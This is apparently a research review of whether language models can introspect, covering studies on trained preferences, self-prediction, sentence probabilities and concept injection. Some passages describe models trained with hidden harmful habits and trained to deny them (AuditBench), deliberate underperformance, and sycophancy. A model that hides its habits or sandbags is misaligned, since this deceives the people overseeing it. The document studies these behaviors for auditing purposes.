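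Training can replace a deep computation with a shallow one. Naphade and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to give randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answer. Afterwards, the model was better at predicting those words, although the training included no questions about the model itself. It had apparently learned a link from each prompt to a word, and the link also worked when the model was asked to predict its own answer. In the proposed experiment, a similar link from a familiar prompt to "wombat" would skip the steps through Mina and Australia.

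Using new names and facts in every test prompt would prevent this. Researchers who used real facts would have to filter out questions that allow memorized shortcuts, as Yang and colleagues did. Teaching the model invented facts through finetuning would work less well, because the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* could not combine two such facts without written reasoning.

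The read-off step can also turn into a lookup, since after thousands of examples a network might have memorized that "wombat" has an even number of vowels. To check for this, researchers could train it on countries and colors and test it on animals, and also on a property that did not appear in training. Singh and colleagues warn that finetuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. A test without finetuning would therefore be useful for models that can already answer hypothetical questions.

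A model trained only on one-step questions might fail at three-step questions because they are unfamiliar. Researchers could train one copy on one-step questions only and another on questions of all depths. If accuracy falls as depth increases only in the first copy, lack of practice is the likely cause.

Extra steps might also make the task harder for reasons unrelated to serial depth, such as difficulty finding the relevant fact in a long list. Gould and colleagues repeated the question within the prompt and found that 50 repetitions raised Opus 4.6's score on a causal reasoning benchmark by 20.3 points, from 23.7 percent, but lowered Opus 4.1's score by 8.5 points. Repetition adds almost no serial depth, so if it made the deep self-reports accurate, a shortage of layers would be a poor explanation for the original failure.

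Researchers could also let the model write down its answer before reporting the property, or let it call a copy of itself, as in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Accuracy should then be high at every depth. If it still falls as depth increases, the questions have some other problem.

A model may also mix strategies, simulating some answers and looking up a description for others. Suppose it simulates half of its answers with the accuracies in the table and uses a stored description that is right 80 percent of the time for the other half. Its overall accuracy would be about 85, 81 and 76 percent as depth increases. This 9-point decline is half the decline under pure self-simulation, so the results would look like those of a model that simulates every answer and loses less accuracy with depth.

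To separate the two, researchers need questions on which the stored description and the real answer disagree. If a model usually names "koala" for Australia but names "wombat" when the question mentions burrows, a report based on the stored description would give the wrong first letter. The share of reports that fit "koala" at each depth would show how often the model relies on that description. If the model simulates its answers to easy questions but uses the stored description for hard ones, that share should rise with depth.

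### A simple habit that is hard to carry out

Even a network that uses stored descriptions might become less accurate with depth on the questions about animals, because it has to identify the country as Australia before it can look up "for Australia, I say wombat". Stored descriptions clearly predict the same accuracy at every depth only if the description applies without those steps. A better experiment would use a tendency that is easy to describe but takes many steps to carry out.

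Researchers could finetune a model to choose the safer of two options in questions about money and the riskier one in questions about travel. The training data would contain only choices, with no description of this habit. In an easy question about money, option A is a savings account and option B is a lottery ticket. In a harder one, option A pays whatever fund K pays, fund K copies fund M, and fund M buys lottery tickets. The model has to follow these links to choose the safer option. It could write out its reasoning before choosing, so that it keeps to its habit at every depth, but it would have to give its self-report immediately.

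For each question, researchers would ask the model, in separate conversations, whether it would choose the safer option and whether it would choose option A. The safer option should be A in half of the questions. Half of the questions should be about money and half about travel, so that always answering "yes" would be right only about half the time.

A model with a stored description such as "safe with money, risky with travel" can report whether it would choose the safer option as soon as it recognizes the subject. If the model keeps to its habit 90 percent of the time, this report is right 90 percent of the time at any depth. To report whether it would choose option A, it also has to work out which option is safer, so this report should become less accurate as the task gets deeper. Under self-simulation, the network has to form its choice before it can answer either question, so both reports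 should become less accurate. Researchers could compare the two reports about the same choice, which controls for differences between easy and hard prompts.

Binder and colleagues mention one such fact, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". A model could hold it as a short description, whereas simulating a multiplication would produce an answer without showing whether it is wrong. They add that if the model had received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from the feedback. Similarly, a flat line for the question about safety would show that the model did not simulate each choice, but a second model trained on the record of choices might learn the habit just as well.

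Self-simulation could still produce a flat line if the network simulated an easier question than the one in the prompt. When asked about fund K, it might silently choose between a savings account and a lottery ticket, then report that it prefers the safe option. To detect this, researchers could finetune another model to reverse its preference whenever an option's terms are indirect. A network that simulates only the easy question would then report the wrong preference on the hard questions.

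## Reporting trained preferences and rates of behavior

A habit such as "safe with money, risky with travel" becomes apparent only over many choices, so one silently simulated choice gives little evidence of it. Several research teams have finetuned models to have hidden preferences or habits, then asked the models to describe them. Others have asked models how often they behave in a certain way. None of these studies varied the depth of the task, but they help show which reports self-simulation could produce and which it probably could not.

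### Five weights for each of 100 characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They made up 100 buying decisions, each with its own character. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

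score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights, and x₁ to x₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, rescaled to a common range. Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The researchers finetuned both models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The examples never mentioned the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character, each in a separate conversation. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight each attribute carried in these choices. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

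The researchers collected self-reports by showing a model two options and asking how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving its choice. They averaged the answers over ten prompts per character. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the learned weights.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any finetuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
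| After finetuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further finetuning on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models did little or no better than chance, so the reports in the second row can't come from general knowledge about condos or Macbeth. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training contained nothing about the tested characters, so it must have helped the models retrieve or express information they already had. Some of the gain may come only from learning the answer format. When asked "how heavily" an attribute counted, a model might report a strong dislike as +80 instead of −80 before this training.

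Training on reports also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, so that they relied on their own ideas about, for instance, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model with similar ideas about the characters might have given the same reports.

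### What one simulated choice could reveal

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for size, −40 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. Condo A is larger than condo B by half the range of sizes, and its ceilings are higher by a quarter of the range of heights. A's score is higher by 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.25 = 30, so Macbeth picks A. If his weights were 10 for size and 90 for ceiling height, he would also pick A, whose score would be higher by 27.5. A network that silently arrives at "A" therefore can't infer from this answer which weights led to it.

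Even if each of the five weights is described only as negative, near zero or positive, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible descriptions. A choice between two options can at best halve the possibilities, so identifying the right description takes at least eight choices. A network could in principle make several choices internally in parallel, but it would have to generate the pairs of condos and then infer the weights from its choices, all within its fixed number of layers.

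The model writes the five numbers one after another, so it has at least one forward pass for each. When it gets to ceiling height, it could simulate a choice between two condos that differ only in ceiling height, without writing it out. This would reveal the weight's sign but not its size, because the size affects the choice only when other attributes favor the other condo.

However, self-simulation could take less computation, because the researchers averaged ten reports. A network could silently choose A and then report a weight for each attribute in proportion to A's lead on it. In the example, it would wrongly report that Macbeth likes high ceilings. Over ten different pairs, such mistakes partly cancel out, because Macbeth more often chooses the option with lower ceilings. If the options differ at random and the silent choices always follow the true weights, the average of ten such reports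 should correlate with those weights at roughly 0.75. That is well above GPT-4o's 0.54, so the correlations alone don't rule out self-simulation.

The ten separate reports would help show whether a model works back from a silent choice or looks the weights up. If it works back from a choice, the weights it reports for Macbeth should vary with the condos it sees, but if it looks them up, they should stay roughly the same.

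### Looking up the weights or reading the valuation

Finetuning on Macbeth's choices might also have created a stored description, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn about this kind of *causal bypassing*. Training produces both a preference and an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the preference, so the model would keep reporting the preference even if it disappeared.

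Alternatively, the network might start to evaluate the two condos as if to choose between them, and base its report on what each attribute contributes to the evaluation. This process uses the same mechanisms as self-simulation, but the report draws on an intermediate step of the computation instead of the final answer.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know which mechanism their models used. One test would be to look at attributes where the weight a model learned differs from the intended one. Suppose the intended weight for ceiling height is −40, but GPT-4o's choices show a weight of −10. If the model's report is a readout of its valuation, it should be about −10. A description that formed separately from the same examples would have its own errors and might well be closer to −40.

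Both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, which also allows a cross-prediction test. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's learned weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the reports would reflect what a model had learned about Macbeth, not privileged access to itself. The study doesn't report this comparison. The same team has since found similar results without characters, which addresses the objection that the reports are about Macbeth and not about the model.

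### Where the preferences sit in the network

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They finetuned the models using *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of reporting the random preferences correctly.

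With lighter training, the largest model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could accurately report the weights it had learned. At an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), its learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its learned weights at only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training never included reports. If the model could infer its weights from a silent choice, its reports should have been fairly good at the early checkpoint, when most of its choices were already right.

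Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapters from successive layers to locate the preferences. The later checkpoint lost or gained its preferences five to six layers earlier in the network than the early one. In another experiment, Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but its reports were markedly better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained. They suspect that a preference has to enter the computation early enough for the network's existing machinery to put it into words. Self-simulation has the same kind of limit, since a network that computes "Fuji" too late has no layers left to work out the spelling.

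They also tested whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. For 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on the early checkpoint and another on the later one, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to each task. With the later checkpoint, contributions to both choosing and reporting peaked at layer 38 of 64. With the early checkpoint, reporting also peaked at layer 38, but choosing peaked at layer 49. The overall similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 for the later checkpoint and 0.08 for the early one, where 1 would mean that the same parts matter in the same proportions.

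This is evidence that the description is not entirely separate from the preference, but with a similarity of only 0.34, the two could still be partly separate. All 32 accurate models are from the later checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones are from the early checkpoint, so the difference might come from the amount of training rather than the accuracy of the reports.

Even if choices and reports came entirely from the same source, that source would not have to be a valuation. The network might store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact in its early layers and use that fact both to choose and to report. The stored description would then cause the behavior it describes, and causal bypassing would not be a concern.

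Before finetuning, all but the smallest models described the weights behind their ordinary choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. That would also explain why GPT-4o reported fairly accurately on how Jean Valjean would choose a cereal.

### Habits that fit in one word

A preference for risk is much simpler than five weights. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller sure one, without describing the habit in the examples. In an exchange that Lindsey cites, the researchers asked a finetuned model about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

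Self-simulation could explain how a model trained to prefer risky options reports that preference accurately. If the model almost always takes the risky option, imagining a single lottery is enough to reveal the habit. It may not even need to imagine one, because a question such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is itself a choice between a risky and a safe option. Morris and Plunkett point out that Betley and colleagues left open whether the preference causes the report or the training data causes both.

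In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces such reports. They finetuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on risky choices using a minimal adapter in a single layer. The model's answers to all the test questions about its habits showed awareness of its risk-seeking, as they did with a much larger adapter in every layer. Adding a single vector, the same for every prompt, to the model's internal states worked equally well. For a model trained to write insecure code, 76 to 87 percent of answers showed awareness with such vectors, compared with 85 percent with the minimal adapter.

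A fixed vector pushes the network in the same direction for every question, so it can't contain a separate calculation for each one. A push towards risk could change both which lottery the model chooses and whether it picks the word "risk" or "safety". The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated to each other, which counts against one general mechanism for describing habits. Lindsey interprets an earlier result with a fixed vector as at least partly a sign of an introspective mechanism. But the vector may just make the word "risk" more likely, in the same way that stimulating neurons for "love" makes a model write "love".

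In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for self-descriptions that are harder to produce by simulation. They finetuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have a known habit, such as adding errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it describe its habit. They also tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden harmful habits and were trained not to admit them. With the adapter, 50 of these models described their habit correctly at least once.

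The researchers asked general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics on certain kinds of prompts. Such questions contain no object-level question to simulate. To find the spelling habit by simulation, the model would first have to imagine a request to fix spelling, out of everything a user might ask. The habit must therefore have left some readable trace in the weights, possibly a stored description. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, even a fixed vector in a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information the model already has.

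The adapter may also have learned what kinds of habits researchers tend to train into models. When it was added to models without such habits, they often described habits from the adapter's training examples. With the adapter, two models that were deliberately underperforming reported this in 33.0 percent of answers, but models with other hidden habits also reported it in 15.8 percent. These false reports make a single description weak evidence. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

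### Asking models how often they misbehave

All of these habits came from deliberate training on consistent examples. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar tested how well models could predict tendencies they already had. They used nine evaluations and nine models from six labs, running three of the models both with and without written reasoning. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushes back. The model's score was the correlation across subjects between the rates it predicted and the measured rates.

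| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with a question about the model itself | +0.04 |
| The same description, with a question about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about the model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions, with a question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact test questions | +0.35 |
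| The measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own behavior no better when asked about themselves (+0.24) than when asked about AI agents in general (+0.28). The gap could be chance, but models with useful self-knowledge should have done better when asked about themselves. With the exact questions, the models' predictions also fit other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). Outside inference is enough to explain these predictions.

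A model can only show self-knowledge where its behavior differs from that of other models. In the task of predicting accuracy on exam subjects, the models mostly found the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the variation was specific to one model. The share was much larger, up to about 97 percent, on two evaluations of whether an agent follows a company's policies. On these evaluations, predictions about the model itself did somewhat better than predictions about AI agents in general (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02). The difference may reflect some self-knowledge or only noise, and the researchers found no stable pattern of self-knowledge on particular evaluations.

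Asking models about themselves did make one difference: on evaluations of harmful behavior, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description. A model asked what it would do often states a policy, such as "I would not", and predicts a rate of exactly zero, but it is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

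### Training on single answers and training on rates

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training with newer models. They finetuned four models on about 30,000 examples, then tested them on new kinds of prompts. Separately, they tested how well the models could predict their own behavior rates from a description.

| Model | Always guessing the most common property | Accuracy on single answers, before and after training | Correlation for behavior rates, before and after training |
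|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers but only slightly better at predicting rates. Showing them the exact test questions made little difference. Llama's correlation rose from +0.45 to +0.50 and Qwen's from +0.23 to +0.24, while the other two got slightly worse. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that simulating a single answer and knowing one's general tendencies are separate abilities.

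In the replication, the only reported baseline for accuracy on single answers was always guessing the most common property. The replication did not report a cross-prediction control, so some of the gain might come from learning what sort of answer each model tends to give, which an outsider could also learn. Binder and colleagues' control makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for an earlier Llama model of the same size. The training did not improve predictions of rates in the replication, and it is unclear how much self-simulation it taught.

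In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to report their own rates directly. They measured how biased each model was towards answering "yes" in 151 categories of questions. This bias varies a great deal between models, so general knowledge of AI systems helps little in predicting it. The training prompts showed a few example questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones the model would answer with "yes". On categories not used in training, the correlation between predicted and actual bias rose from −0.17 to +0.72 for DeepSeek and from +0.76 to +0.95 for Gemma.

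The training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to describe. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its bias before training and at 0.85 with its bias after training, so they partly described an earlier version of the model. The researchers write that Llama, whose bias changed most, had the same problem. Their table contradicts this, with correlations of 0.74 for Llama's bias before training and 0.93 for its bias after training.

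A change in behavior can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. In the evaluation of demographic discrimination, Gemma's predictions about itself improved by 0.41 after training on rates. But predictions of Gemma's behavior based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining 0.29 may reflect self-knowledge. The training produced no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam subjects.

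### Whether a rate exists inside a forward pass

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why the gains are so narrow. The forward pass that produces an answer contains the information about that answer, so finetuning only has to connect the report to that information. But no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model gives in on astronomy questions, so finetuning could only add a lookup from a type of question to a number.

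A lookup for the trained categories explains their results only partly, because it can't explain why DeepSeek's predictions improved so much on categories it had not trained on. DeepSeek might have learned a broader rule about which kinds of questions it tends to answer with "yes". It might also have worked out a tentative answer to each example question and averaged them. A network can work out these answers in parallel, and adding eight numbers in pairs takes only three rounds. One forward pass can therefore compute the rate over the questions in a prompt, though it doesn't compute the rate over all astronomy questions.

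The need to average also can't be the only obstacle. When the models saw the exact test questions, they made a separate prediction for each one and the researchers did the averaging, but the correlation was still only +0.24. On the sycophancy evaluation, part of the difficulty may be that the model has to anticipate its answer, the user's objection and its reply. This is a longer simulation than picking out the second word of one answer, and in the evaluations of agents the model would have to anticipate a series of actions.

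Plunkett and colleagues' result may not be a counterexample, even though a weight for ceiling height is also a general fact about many choices. The weight affects every choice between condos, so the network must represent it in some form each time. A model's rate of giving in on astronomy questions is probably different. It results from many separate causes, such as how sure the model is of each answer, and the network may never use the rate itself. On this reading, a model can report a disposition accurately if the network uses the corresponding quantity to produce the behavior and that quantity is available early enough in the network.

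An outsider could not have guessed Plunkett and colleagues' weights, which were random, but could have predicted Blandfort and Pawar's models fairly well from general knowledge about AI systems, because the models behaved alike on many evaluations. To compare the studies directly, researchers could train a model to give in at a different random rate for each subject, such as 30 percent for astronomy and 70 percent for history. If the model could then report these rates without being trained to report them, as GPT-4o did with the weights, the difficulty in *Strangers to Themselves* would come from how ordinary rates arise, not from reporting rates in general.

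## Reporting the model's present internal state

A model's rate of giving in on astronomy questions may not exist anywhere in a forward pass. Other facts do exist there while the model reads a question, such as the probability it assigns to the next word, or whether a researcher has just altered the states in a middle layer. If a network has direct access to any facts about itself, they should be facts like these. But a correct report is weak evidence of direct access if the network could have worked out an answer and reported a property of that answer, or inferred the fact from the text, as an outsider would.

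### Which of two sentences is more probable

A language model assigns a probability to each successive word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sentence. Linguists use sentence probabilities to measure what a model has learned about grammar. If a model assigns a higher probability to "The keys are on the table" than to "The keys is on the table", it has learned the rule for subject-verb agreement in some form. Linguists can also ask the model which sentence is better.

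Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without any finetuning. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they calculated two scores:

Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Meta = log P("1") − log P("2"), when a prompt asks which sentence is better and "1" stands for S₁

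Each Meta score is an average over both orders of the sentences, in case a model favors whichever comes first. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer the question, its Meta scores should correlate with its Direct scores.

The models mostly picked the grammatical sentence under both methods. Pairs that every model gets right can't reveal self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues kept only the 294 of 1,048 pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's Meta and Direct scores on these pairs was never above 0.25.

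A model's statements might still fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. Cross-prediction leaves open that a model wins only because it is most similar to itself, so Song and colleagues included some near twins, OLMo models that differ only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured how well model A's statements fit model B's probabilities for every pair, including A with itself, and fitted this equation:

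fit(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c

Here, fit is the correlation between A's Meta scores and B's Direct scores. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' Direct scores, which is 1 when A and B are the same model. The constant c depends on how the models are related (twins, versions with and without instruction training, members of one family, or unrelated) and is 0 when they are the same. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, c would be negative for every pair of different models.

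Song and colleagues found no such effect. The slope b was 0.10, so more similar models fit better. But c was not significantly different from 0 for twins or for versions with and without instruction training, and it was +0.05 for members of one family and for unrelated models. A model's statements fit its own probabilities slightly less well than the trend across other models would predict.

A second experiment used simpler questions, in which the models saw the beginning of a text and chose the better of two next words. These questions resemble Binder and colleagues' hypothetical questions, because a self-simulating network would only have to form its next-word probabilities and compare two of them. The texts came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Questions about the last two have no correct answer, so shared knowledge can't make the models agree.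 The result was the same for all four kinds of text.

### What self-simulation would look like in the equation

Suppose a network simulates itself perfectly, so that its Meta scores equal its Direct scores. Its fit with any model B then equals its similarity to B. The equation would give b = 1 and c = 0, and the researchers would find no advantage for the model itself, even though every report came from its own computation. The absence of a negative c therefore doesn't count against self-simulation.

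The slope is more informative. If the read-off step adds random errors, the fit should shrink in proportion to the similarity between the models. For example, if a model's statements fit its own probabilities at 0.20, they should fit those of a model with a similarity of 0.5 at 0.10. A slope of only 0.10 means that the statements reflect little of what distinguishes one model's probabilities from another's. The positive c for unrelated models suggests that much of the fit comes from something all the models share, such as general knowledge of grammar. Basing the statements on that knowledge is outside inference.

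The read-off step may also be unusually hard here. The final probabilities exist only after the top layer, so a report made in the same pass would have to use estimates from earlier layers. For the grammar questions, the network would also have to add up the values for every word in both sentences.

Song and colleagues suggest that their result may explain Binder and colleagues' finding, since that study did not control for similarity between the models beyond giving both the same examples. This is a good objection to the view that models predict themselves better because they have a special faculty for observing themselves. It is much weaker against self-simulation, which predicts that similarity will matter. A near twin of Llama might predict Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, because the twin runs almost the same computation.

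The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues' models scored roughly at the baseline before finetuning, and Song and colleagues tested only models without such finetuning. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, although they found no difference when they repeated the analysis with only their largest models. The twins, which are the best control, were all fairly small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

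### Guessing the temperature

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature, which sets how randomly it picks words, was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection.

The model has no obvious internal state that reflects its sampling temperature, because temperature normally changes the probabilities only after they leave the top layer. The only trace is in the words the model has already written. An outsider can read these too, but the model may have an advantage, because it could compare each word with the probability it had given that word. Many improbable words would suggest a high temperature. This would be similar to self-simulation, since the model would be reworking its own predictions.

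In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft) and to report whether its temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence, or simply a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

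The researchers then compared three ways of judging whether a sentence was written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). The model that wrote the sentence judged it immediately or in a new conversation, or a different model judged it. Accuracy was no better than chance in any of the three cases, so models had no advantage in judging their own sentences.

This is good evidence that the models judged by style. It is weaker evidence that they lack privileged access, since one short sentence may carry too little information about temperature for any model to guess it well. An advantage from privileged access would be easier to find with longer texts, from which an outside model can guess the temperature better than chance.

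### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues tried to make models report their activations, the numbers in their internal states, more directly. They ran short descriptions of actions through Llama models, measured how far each internal state pointed in a chosen direction, and labeled the descriptions based on that measurement. The model then had to label new descriptions after seeing labeled examples. Because the labels came from the model's own states, the researchers took its success as evidence of self-monitoring.

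Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do equally well using only the network's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. One of the directions separated descriptions of ethical violations from harmless ones, so a model could succeed by recognizing violations. When the researchers derived the direction from randomly shuffled labels, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The shuffled direction describes the network's states just as much as the original does, so a network that monitored those states could in principle have reported it.

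They got a similar result for a task in which models had to report how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. Llama 3 70B chose the correct one of three strength levels for its original belief 46 percent of the time, and a classifier that saw only the names involved was right 50 percent of the time. Inferences that an outside observer could also make are enough to explain both sets of reports.

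### Injecting a concept and asking about it

An experimenter can rule out inference from the text by changing the model's states while leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this with *concept injection*. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's states for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average states for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Adding this pattern to the states during a new conversation makes the model behave as if it were processing the concept of bread.

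Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excluded trials in which the model could have noticed the concept in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the network. None of the publicly released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

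Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes by asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Injection did not produce more yeses. Lindsey also tested whether the model said it detected a thought in order to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 percent. The prompt's explanation did matter. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

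Self-simulation could explain part of a successful report. A network could identify the injected concept by silently forming the word it is inclined to say, much as it forms "Fuji", and then reporting that word. But a network is always inclined towards some word, so this doesn't explain how it says yes only after an injection. To do that, it must also detect that something about its state doesn't fit the context. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that detects anomalies, which would be closer to monitoring an internal state than to simulating an answer.

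### A prompt that produces the same report

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state was unusual only in trials with an injection. The model could therefore succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had altered its states. To distinguish these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the network alone but put a passage in the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with X".

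Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a substantial detection rate. But they also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Gemma 3 27B reported injected thoughts more often after such a prompt (48.5 percent of trials) than after a real injection (10.9 percent).

These models could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected, so the researchers ran a second test that added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one wording of the question.

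| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama usually detected that something had happened but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to the injection. With another wording, its accuracy was near chance and it mostly chose "injected thought". Singh and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to anything irregular is enough to explain the reports.

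In the table, Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after the passage, so its reports do carry some information about the source. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a network could monitor the content of its states without knowing where that content came from. Their control is therefore good evidence against the claim that models detect interventions as such, but weaker evidence that they don't monitor their states at all.

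It is also unclear how well the result carries over to Claude, which the researchers could not test because outsiders have no access to its activations. In their main experiment, Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, while Claude detected them best about two thirds of the way through its layers. A change at layer 2 is almost a change to the input, which may explain why Llama confused it with a manipulated prompt. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers searched only up to layer 31 of 64.

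### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and counted detections separately from correct identifications. The rates depended on the injection layer.

| Model | Reported an injected thought | Also named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
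|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9% | 1.3 to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7% | 0.7 to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to the injected concept instead, such as "butter" for "bread".

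Three further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, the researchers changed the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to "Bread.", which gave it a visible hint. For Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by no more than 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or upper layers. In the third, Qwen wrote about 12 words before naming a wrong concept and about 15 to 43 before naming the right one, depending on the layer.

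Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. A correct name comes mostly from the injection, which keeps pushing the model towards the word until the model writes it. This fits Lindsey's experiment, which suggested that naming needs only the ordinary process that produces a word, while the initial "yes" might require monitoring.

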